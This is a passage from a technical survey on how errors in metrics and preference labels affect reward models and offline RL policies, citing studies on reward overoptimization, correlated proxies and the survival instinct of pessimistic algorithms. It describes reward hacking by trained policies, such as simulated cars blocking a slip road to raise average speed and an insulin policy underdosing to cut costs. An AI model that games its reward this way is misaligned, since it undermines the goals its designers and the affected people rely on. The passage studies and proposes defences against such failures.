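If several safe plans differ little in quality, selection by even a fairly accurate metric can depend mostly on its error. With a spread of 0.05 in true value and 0.1 in error, the error's share is 80%. In practice, sampled plans resemble each other, so 1,024 of them offer less choice than 1,024 independent ones, and both the gain in true value and the inflation of the score are smaller.

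When the metric overrates a plan, a label that ranks it above a much lower-scoring plan will usually still be right. But training on that label raises the probability of the overrated plan. A more accurate label doesn't solve this if the metric failed to identify a better available plan.

#### Errors with heavy tails

Selection becomes much less useful when very large errors are fairly common. Suppose the true values are the same as before, but the errors follow Student's t distribution with two degrees of freedom. Most errors are still modest, but about one in 200 exceeds 10, which would essentially never happen with the normal distribution. Among 1,024 candidates, about five have an error that large, while the best true value is only around 3.2. The selected plan therefore almost always has a huge error, and its true value averages about 0.1, hardly better than a random choice. Sampling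 more candidates here eventually makes the selected plan worse.

PDMS can't produce errors of this size because it stays between 0 and 1. A learned reward model with unbounded output can, and so can a metric that divides by a quantity close to zero. Capping such scores removes the extreme errors but also some distinctions between very good candidates.

#### Errors added by the reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a fixed "gold-standard" reward model instead of human judges to label the data for a second, proxy reward model. They then optimized against the proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by choosing the best of several answers, and measured the gold-standard score. The relationship between optimization and this score differed between the two methods and changed smoothly with the size of the proxy model.

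When preference labels are computed from a metric, the metric corresponds to the gold-standard model. Rescoring the trained policy with the metric can therefore expose errors that the reward model added, but not errors in the metric itself.

### When a good correlation breaks down

Designers often justify a metric by showing that it correlates with what they care about. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, explain that this correlation can break down once a policy optimizes the metric, because training changes the behaviour on which the correlation was measured.

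In one simulation, a few automated cars share a motorway with human drivers. The real goal is to reduce total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. In normal traffic, higher speeds go with shorter journeys. The trained cars learned to block a slip road, which kept the motorway fast while the cars behind them waited indefinitely. Human drivers almost never do this, so the correlation seen in normal traffic gave no evidence about it.

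The researchers prove a limit on how much can go wrong. Let $r$ be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. Measure gains over the base policy in standard deviations of each reward. Then

$$\text{true gain} \ \ge\ \frac{1}{r}\Bigl(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Bigr)$$

Here $\chi^2$ measures how differently the two policies distribute their time among situations and actions. It is 0 if the distributions are identical. It is 1 if the new policy spends all its time on situations and actions that take up half of the base policy's time, and visits each twice as often. If the proxy gain and $\chi^2$ are both 1, the true gain is at least 0.63 with $r = 0.9$ and at least 0.27 with $r = 0.5$. If the proxy gain were only 0.4 with the same $\chi^2$, the bound would be slightly negative even with $r = 0.9$, so the true reward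 could have fallen.

#### Penalising changes in the situations reached

The bound is a reason to penalise $\chi^2$ during training. The usual penalty in preference training compares only the probabilities of actions in each situation, so it can miss small changes to each action that add up over a long task. For example, in a simulation of insulin treatment, the proxy rewarded low insulin costs, and a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step produced blood glucose far outside the healthy range.

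The table shows the true rewards in three simulations, where higher (less negative) is better. Laidlaw and colleagues trained every policy except the first and last on the faulty proxy.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic restrictions | Insulin (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy, usual action penalty | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
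| Proxy, $\chi^2$ penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Optimizing the proxy without a penalty was disastrous in all three settings. The $\chi^2$ penalty recovered most of the possible improvement in traffic and insulin treatment, but little of it in the pandemic simulation. These results are somewhat optimistic because the researchers used the true reward to choose the strength of each penalty, which a designer who has only a metric can't do. The theory recommends a strength, but calculating it requires the correlation $r$, which the designer would have to estimate from expert judgements.

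The two penalties measure the same change for a driving planner that makes one choice per scene, but they can differ a lot for sepsis treatment over as many as 18 steps. A policy that stays close to the doctors' doses at each step may still lead patients into unfamiliar conditions. The researchers ran each policy in a simulator to see which situations it reached, and they leave offline training to future work. Offline methods have to rely instead on pessimism about actions that the records barely cover.

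### Correct labels with a wrong lesson

A reward model can also learn the wrong goal from accurate labels. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) gives an example from a small grid in which a robot waters tomatoes. The true reward counts only the first visit to each plant. The labels always favoured the robot that visited more tomato squares, but the pairs didn't show that repeated visits were worthless. After 1,800 comparisons, one reward model had learned to reward every visit, and the policy stayed on a single tomato square.

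Correct labels can also lead to errors in the policy when the trajectories come from people or policies of different skill. Suppose one doctor makes a good first decision and then treats the patient badly, while another starts badly and recovers. A metric may correctly score the second patient's outcome higher. A learning algorithm that treats both doctors as acting optimally after the first decision will then rank the second doctor's first decision higher.

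Some preference methods treat every segment as if an optimal policy had produced it, so they attribute differences in skill to chance in the environment. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (Cho, Ju and colleagues, 2025) calls this likelihood mismatch. Their method records which policy produced each segment and accounts for how far that policy falls short of the best one. The researchers tested it on simulated robot tasks, where this information is available. Hospital records may show which doctor was on duty, but they don't contain that doctor's full treatment policy. That policy would have to be estimated, and the unrecorded differences between patients that already complicate the sepsis labels would complicate the estimate too.

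### Repairing a metric with human comparisons

Detecting a systematic error requires information from outside the metric. Wang, Ou and colleagues argue in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment* that judging the metric by the policy it trains can mislead, because unstable training can make a good reward look bad, and a policy that exploits a flawed reward can make it look good. They instead use preference pairs to build a series of policies, starting with one that imitates the rejected trajectories and improving towards the preferred ones, and then check whether the reward ranks these policies in the same order. This assumes that the preferred trajectories come from an expert. If they were selected using the metric, the test would inherit its errors, so a person should select them.

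Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use human-style comparisons to correct a reward instead of replacing it. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, keeps the original proxy and adds a learned correction $g$:

$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r_{\text{proxy}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s')$$

Here $s'$ is the state that follows action $a$. The method trains a policy on the current reward and runs it alongside a reference policy. A judge compares trajectories from the two policies. The method then fits the correction to all comparisons so far and repeats the cycle. If the trained policy is exploiting the proxy, its trajectories will tend to lose to the reference policy's.

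The loss function discourages unnecessary corrections to the proxy. When the proxy already ranks a pair of trajectories correctly, the loss keeps the correction close to zero for both. When the proxy ranks them incorrectly, the loss keeps the correction close to zero only for the preferred trajectory, so training tends to lower the reward of the overrated one. These restrictions weaken as the proxy improves.

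In the earlier two-action example, suppose a person would prefer action A, which the metric scored 0.7, to action B, which it scored 0.8. The repair would tend to lower B's score, perhaps to 0.5, even though the actual error was that A's score was too low. A and B would then be in the right order, but a third action with a correct score of 0.6 would wrongly rank above B, and only further comparisons could reveal that.

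The method was tested on four simulated tasks, including versions of the traffic, pandemic and insulin problems above. After two rounds, it did better than all the alternatives on three and matched the best one on traffic. The alternatives included learning a reward from comparisons alone and training on the faulty proxy with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Repair worked even in the insulin task, where the proxy also penalised good treatment because of its cost. However, training for longer on the repaired insulin reward made the policy worse, so some exploitable errors remained.

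Each round used 361 comparisons for traffic and the tomato grid, 1,521 for insulin and 6,241 for the pandemic. At ten seconds per comparison, labeling a round would take between one and 17 hours, though judging a long treatment record would take much longer. The benchmark's true reward generated all the labels, so the experiments don't show how well the method would work with labels from people who disagree or who overlook the same fault that the metric fails to capture.

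The repair also needs new trajectories from each policy, which makes it unsuitable for patients. It would be easier to adapt to driving plans, because a simulator can show the policy's plan next to the human driver's without putting a car on the road. People could then compare a small number of plan pairs, mainly from scenes where PDMS or its successor is likely to be wrong. DriveCritic's 1,166 labelled pairs are close to what this would require, but several annotators would need to judge them first.

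## When the recorded data hide or limit a wrong label

A wrong label harms a policy only if training on it can change the policy's behaviour. Offline algorithms keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour, so if most of that behaviour is good, training on a useless reward can still produce a good policy. This limits the damage from a bad metric, but it also means that a good policy is only weak evidence that the labels are correct.

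### Good policies from wrong rewards

In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) kept the states and actions of standard datasets but replaced every reward. They tried zero rewards, random rewards between 0 and 1, and the true rewards with the sign reversed. They didn't use preference pairs, but a reward model could produce rewards like these if its labels were uninformative or backwards.

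One of their tasks is the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns a point for each step it stays upright, plus a bonus for moving forward. An episode ends when the robot falls or after 1,000 steps. The table shows the results for ATAC, an algorithm that trains the policy against a deliberately low estimate of its value. A score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 an expert one.

| Source of the data | Recorded behaviour | Imitation | True reward | Zero | Random | Reversed |
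|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 1.2 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| Partly trained policy | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Many policies from one training run | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Partly trained and expert policies | 64.8 | 53.6 | 104.2 | 106.4 | 92.2 | 90.4 |
| Expert policy | 108.5 | 110.6 | 111.1 | 110.9 | 110.7 | 110.9 |

When trained with the reversed reward on data from the partly trained policy, the hopper stayed upright for an average of 998 steps, compared with 808 under the true reward and 457 in the recordings. A policy that only maximised the reversed reward would fall over immediately or hop backwards.

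Li and colleagues tested four other algorithms: PSPI, which is pessimistic in a similar way to ATAC; implicit and conservative Q-learning, the more common methods described earlier; and the decision transformer, which predicts actions from a desired total reward. Whenever the rewards were wrong, they also removed the recorded steps in which the hopper falls. The next table again uses data from the partly trained policy, and it therefore includes results for the true reward with the same steps removed.

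| Algorithm | True reward | True reward, falls removed | Zero | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAC | 84.8 | 88.1 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| PSPI | 94.5 | 87.2 | 88.4 | 92.7 | 89.4 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 57.4 | 43.0 | 53.1 | 59.0 | 63.0 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 85.0 | 46.3 | 55.0 | 36.9 | 89.0 |
| Decision transformer | 62.4 | – | 63.5 | 63.3 | 62.6 |

Removing the falls nearly halves conservative Q-learning's score even with the true reward, so the method's weak results with zero and random rewards may have little to do with the rewards. The removal also explains most of the odd result in the first row of the earlier table, because it raises the true reward's score on the random data from 5.6 to 18.8, close to the scores for the wrong rewards.

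The study took about 16,000 training runs and included 15 datasets of simulated locomotion and 15 robot-arm tasks. In the robot-arm task of inserting a peg, ATAC succeeded in 82% of attempts with the true reward and 92% with the reversed one, compared with 58% for imitation. Wrong rewards greatly reduced success on some other tasks. When the robot had to insert an object by hand, success fell from 80% with the true reward to 36% when every reward was set to zero.

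These results are somewhat optimistic because Li and colleagues used the true score to choose the strength of pessimism separately for each dataset and reward, which a designer who has only a metric can't do. For ATAC on the partly trained hopper data, the best setting was 1 for the reversed reward and 100 for the zero and random rewards.

### How staying within the data helps

Li and colleagues explain the effect with a small grid. An agent has 20 steps to reach a key without touching lava. It earns 1 point for reaching the key, loses 1 for touching lava, and loses 0.01 for each other step. After reaching the key, the agent can stay there without losing points. Of the dataset's 500 runs, 100 follow the best path to the key and 400 go into the lava. A run ends when the agent touches lava.

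Imitation copies the most common behaviour and goes into the lava. Its total is −1.19, made up of −1 for the lava and −0.01 for each of the other 19 steps. A pessimistic algorithm reaches the key and scores 0.92, the best possible total, whether it is trained on the true, zero, random or reversed rewards.

The algorithm works backwards from the last step. If a run stops early, the data don't show what comes next, so the algorithm assigns a very low value there. A run that lasts all 20 steps ends with a value of 0. When all rewards are zero, the path to the key is worth about 0, while the path into the lava gets the very low value.

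With the reversed rewards, the lava path earns 1 and the path to the key earns −0.92. But if the algorithm assigns −5 to the missing continuation, the lava path is worth only about −4, less than the path to the key.

The wrong rewards contain no useful information about the lava, but the lengths of the runs do. Li and colleagues call this a length bias. Imitation can't use it, because every action on the way to the lava is common in the data. An algorithm has to take later steps into account to detect that the recorded runs end there.

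This is also why they removed the hopper's falls. If the data mark a fall as the normal end of an episode, the algorithm can treat lying on the ground as a state it is allowed to stay in. Without those steps, falling leads to states outside the data. The robot-arm tasks also needed an adjustment, so the researchers ended each run when it reached the goal. In the original benchmark, successful and failed runs all last 500 steps, which generally gives no such bias.

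The same choice arises with patient records. If a dataset codes death as an ordinary end of treatment, dying doesn't take a patient outside the data, so this kind of pessimism does nothing to prevent it. Dropping the last step for patients who died would put death outside the data, but it would also bring survival back as a hidden label. A long stay in intensive care also isn't generally better than a short one, because patients who recover quickly leave early.

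### The theorem and positive data bias

Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves a constrained problem. It maximises the reward it receives, right or wrong, among policies that stay within the data for the whole task. They call this tendency a survival instinct. The resulting policy is close to the best possible one under the true reward if:

- the data cover the situations and actions that the best policy would encounter;
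- the dataset is large and the algorithm is pessimistic enough;
- the wrong rewards are bounded, and a slight chance of leaving the data can't bring a large gain in them;
- the data have a positive bias, meaning that the policies the wrong reward favours among those that stay within the data are also good under the true reward.

The last condition is the demanding one. Let $V(\pi)$ be the true value of a policy, $\pi^*$ the best policy, and $\Pi(\tilde r)$ the policies that do best on a wrong reward $\tilde r$ while staying within the data. Leaving out a small allowance for approximate solutions, the condition is

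$$\max_{\tilde r}\ \max_{\pi \in \Pi(\tilde r)} \bigl[V(\pi^*) - V(\pi)\bigr] \le \varepsilon$$

where the first maximum covers every wrong reward under consideration. A small $\varepsilon$ means that none of these rewards can do much harm.

Data from an optimal policy meet this condition for any bounded reward, because following that policy is the only way to stay within the data. Data from poor policies can also meet it because of length bias, as in the grid. In the third case, which is the most relevant to metrics, the metric ranks policies correctly as long as they stay within the data, so its mistakes about other behaviour do no harm. For example, the metric from the previous section that overrated a few crashes would be much less dangerous with a pessimistic algorithm if the recordings contained no crashes.

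#### Why broader data can weaken the protection

Researchers usually want varied data because a policy can then learn from better behaviour, but more variety can also increase the loss from a wrong reward. Suppose the data allow three treatment strategies with true values of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0. Picking the worst instead of the best means a loss of 0.2. If new records add strategies with values of 1.3 and 0.1, a correct reward can lead to a better policy, but a wrong one can lead to a loss of 1.2.

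The hopper results fit this pattern. With the true reward, ATAC scored 101.5 when trained on data from many policies and 84.8 when trained on data from a single partly trained policy. With the reversed reward, it scored 48.1 on the first dataset and 91.5 on the second.

The half-cheetah task, which simulates a two-legged runner, has no length bias because every episode lasts 1,000 steps. On a mixture of data from partly trained and expert policies, ATAC scored 91.5 with the true reward and between 41.0 and 46.4 with the wrong rewards. Imitation, which ignores rewards, scored 67.9, so it did better than ATAC with any of the wrong rewards.

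Li and colleagues suggest a rough measure of positive bias: the best achievable score divided by the gap between that score and the worst result under the zero, random and reversed rewards. With 100 as the best score, the measure is about 12 for the single-policy hopper data, 1.9 for the many-policy hopper data and 1.7 for the mixed half-cheetah data.

#### Safety without safety labels in training

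The theorem also implies that if all recorded states are safe and a policy can stay among them, a pessimistic algorithm will rarely leave them, whatever the rewards. Li and colleagues tested this on 16 simulated navigation tasks by deleting every step with a safety cost and training on the rest with the true task reward. ATAC stayed within the cost limit on nine tasks, compared with seven for the best specialised safety algorithm for each task, chosen from published results.

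On two tasks in which a simulated car had to drive in a circle, ATAC's cost was more than five times the limit, although the training data contained no costly steps. The researchers suspect that a safe policy is hard to learn from these datasets, since the specialised algorithms also struggled there. Deleting the costly steps also requires identifying them, so a metric used for this purpose would still have to label dangerous steps correctly.

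### Constant rewards on standard benchmarks

Shin and colleagues independently found the same problem while looking for tasks to test learned rewards on. They replaced the rewards in 17 datasets with zero or each dataset's average reward. The table shows results for advantage-weighted regression, which imitates recorded actions but gives more weight to those with better outcomes. Scores are comparable only within a row.

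| Task and data | True reward | Average reward at every step | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, partly trained policy | 1,152.1 | 1,192.8 | 963.6 |
| Hopper, random policy | 123.3 | 129.8 | 29.1 |
| Half-cheetah, partly trained policy | 4,096.0 | 3,984.4 | 3,898.3 |
| Half-cheetah, expert policy | 467.8 | 511.1 | 493.1 |
| Larger maze, trips between random points | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 |
| Merging traffic, random policy | 160.3 | 85.2 | 85.6 |

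By their measure, the true reward mattered little for 12 of the 17 datasets. It mattered most for the mazes and merging traffic. This makes sense for the mazes, where the recorded trips go to many destinations and only the reward shows which one is the goal.

With zero rewards, advantage-weighted regression becomes plain imitation, which explains why it does well on good data. Imitation doesn't explain Li and colleagues' result on hopper data from a partly trained policy, where ATAC with zero rewards scored 94.0 and imitation scored 53.3. There, ATAC needed to look ahead and avoid falling.

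A match with the true reward also means little when both policies are poor. On the half-cheetah expert data, training with the true reward led to a score of only 467.8, compared with 4,096.0 on the partly trained policy's data. The algorithm evidently made poor use of the expert data, so this comparison can't show whether a better algorithm would have benefited from the reward.

Hopper episodes can end early, so even a constant positive reward favors longer ones. On the random hopper data, training with a constant positive reward scored 129.8, compared with 29.1 for zero rewards. Half-cheetah episodes can't end early, and the two constants gave similar results there.

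When a reward model is trained on preferences between segments of equal length, adding a constant to the reward of every step doesn't change the comparisons, so the labels can't determine that constant. It can still strongly affect how much the policy favors longer episodes. If an episode ends when the agent falls, the policy may stay upright because of an arbitrary offset in the reward model, whether or not the labels were good.

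### Repeating the training with wrong labels

A designer can find out how much the metric labels contribute by repeating the training with uninformative or reversed labels. This requires extra computing but no new annotation.

Constant labels give every pair a preference of one half. Training on them gives a reward model no signal to rate one trajectory above another, and gives DPO no signal to move the policy away from the reference. For DriveDPO, a run with constant labels would also show how much of the gain came from longer training.

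Permuted labels come from shuffling the metric's scores among the trajectories before forming pairs. This keeps the distribution of scores but breaks their connection with behaviour. Tan and colleagues shuffled their sepsis grades to check the learned reward, and the same test can be extended to the trained policy.

Reversing the labels swaps the winner and loser of each pair, which under the Bradley–Terry model flips the sign of every difference in total reward. This is the harshest of these tests because it favours the behaviour that scores worse on the metric.

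Suppose a policy trained on the metric labels scores 90 on a held-out measure. If policies trained on constant, permuted and reversed labels score 88, 89 and 87, the data and the algorithm account for nearly all of the result. If they score 70, 68 and 40, the labels made a large difference. The measure still has to be independent of the metric, because if the two share errors, the policy trained on reversed labels would score poorly even where the metric was wrong.

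Every version in the comparison needs the same tuning, the same reward offset and several training runs. In one of Li and colleagues' hopper experiments with random rewards, the two runs used to tune PSPI averaged 101.1, but ten new runs with the chosen setting averaged 58.8. A comparison based on the first two runs could have led to the wrong conclusion.

Some recent studies already take such precautions. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) trains one policy on zero rewards and another on the true reward for every offline task, to check that the reward makes a difference on that dataset. On most tasks, policies trained on learned rewards score between these two. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) avoids the survival instinct by running its main experiments outside the benchmark that Li and colleagues criticised, on data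 from exploratory behaviour, where the reward should matter more. These precautions are sensible for benchmark studies, but they don't test whether records of careful hospital care or driving protect a policy from a bad metric.

### Careful and careless recorded practice

A pessimistic policy can learn a metric's systematic error only if the recordings contain the behaviour that the metric wrongly scores higher. If every recorded driver steers round a stopped vehicle, the policy can't easily learn to wait behind it, even if the metric scores waiting higher. Hospital data may offer similar protection. If doctors never gave a dangerous dose to a certain kind of patient, a pessimistic algorithm should avoid that dose for such patients even if the metric would score it higher.

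Good labels lose their influence in the same way. On the expert hopper data, training with the true reward scored only 0.5 points higher than imitation. Or suppose every doctor in a medical dataset gave at least two litres of fluid to patients who would have done better with half a litre. An accurate metric could rank two litres above four, but a pessimistic policy would still avoid half a litre because the data contain no examples of it. Li and colleagues warn that social biases in recorded decisions can persist for the same reason, even after relabelling with a different reward.

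A wrong reward that did no harm with one dataset may become harmful if the team adds more varied records, weakens the pessimism or reuses the reward model for trial-and-error learning in a simulator. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) learned rewards from fixed preference data and then trained policies online. On its six tasks, most methods often rewarded an irrelevant feature, and the policies then earned little true reward. These tasks differ from Li and colleagues' tasks, so the contrast doesn't isolate the effect of pessimism, but it does show why a reward model needs a new test before anyone uses it with a different algorithm.

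### DPO on newly sampled plans

Li and colleagues' proof covers ATAC, PSPI and several other algorithms that assign low values to whatever is missing from the data. It doesn't cover implicit or conservative Q-learning, which they tested only in experiments, so it gives no guarantee for Tan and colleagues' sepsis policy. The proof also doesn't cover DPO, which doesn't estimate whether an action will eventually lead outside the data.

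For a driving planner that makes one decision per scene, looking further ahead matters less than where the preference pairs come from. DriveDPO deliberately includes plans that hit something or leave the road in its sampled pairs, so they lack the positive bias that careful human driving might provide. If the labels were reversed, a dangerous plan would be preferred in almost every pair, whereas a pessimistic algorithm trained only on the human drives would have few such plans to learn from.

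DriveDPO has other restraints. All its plans resemble paths that people drove somewhere, although a turn that is safe in one scene can lead into a wall in another. The drift penalty and the pretraining loss also limit how far the policy moves. But a wrong simulator score corrupts both the pretraining loss and the labels, leaving similarity to the human driver as the only independent information.

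The method of Pace and colleagues also combines sampling with explicit pessimism. It learns a model of the environment from recorded data and collects preferences on trajectories simulated in that model. It is optimistic when choosing which trajectories to compare, but pessimistic about behaviour outside the data. Its guarantee on the number of comparisons needed depends on how well the data cover the best policy. The method is closer than DPO to the setting of Li and colleagues' theorem, but this guarantee doesn't show what happens when the labels are wrong.

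It is not yet known whether DPO on sampled plans has any comparable protection. Researchers could test this directly by repeating DriveDPO's second stage with constant and reversed labels and counting the resulting collisions in the simulator. If the policy trained on reversed labels still drove safely, the restraints would account for most of its safety. If it crashed often, the original policy's safety would depend heavily on correct labels from the simulator.
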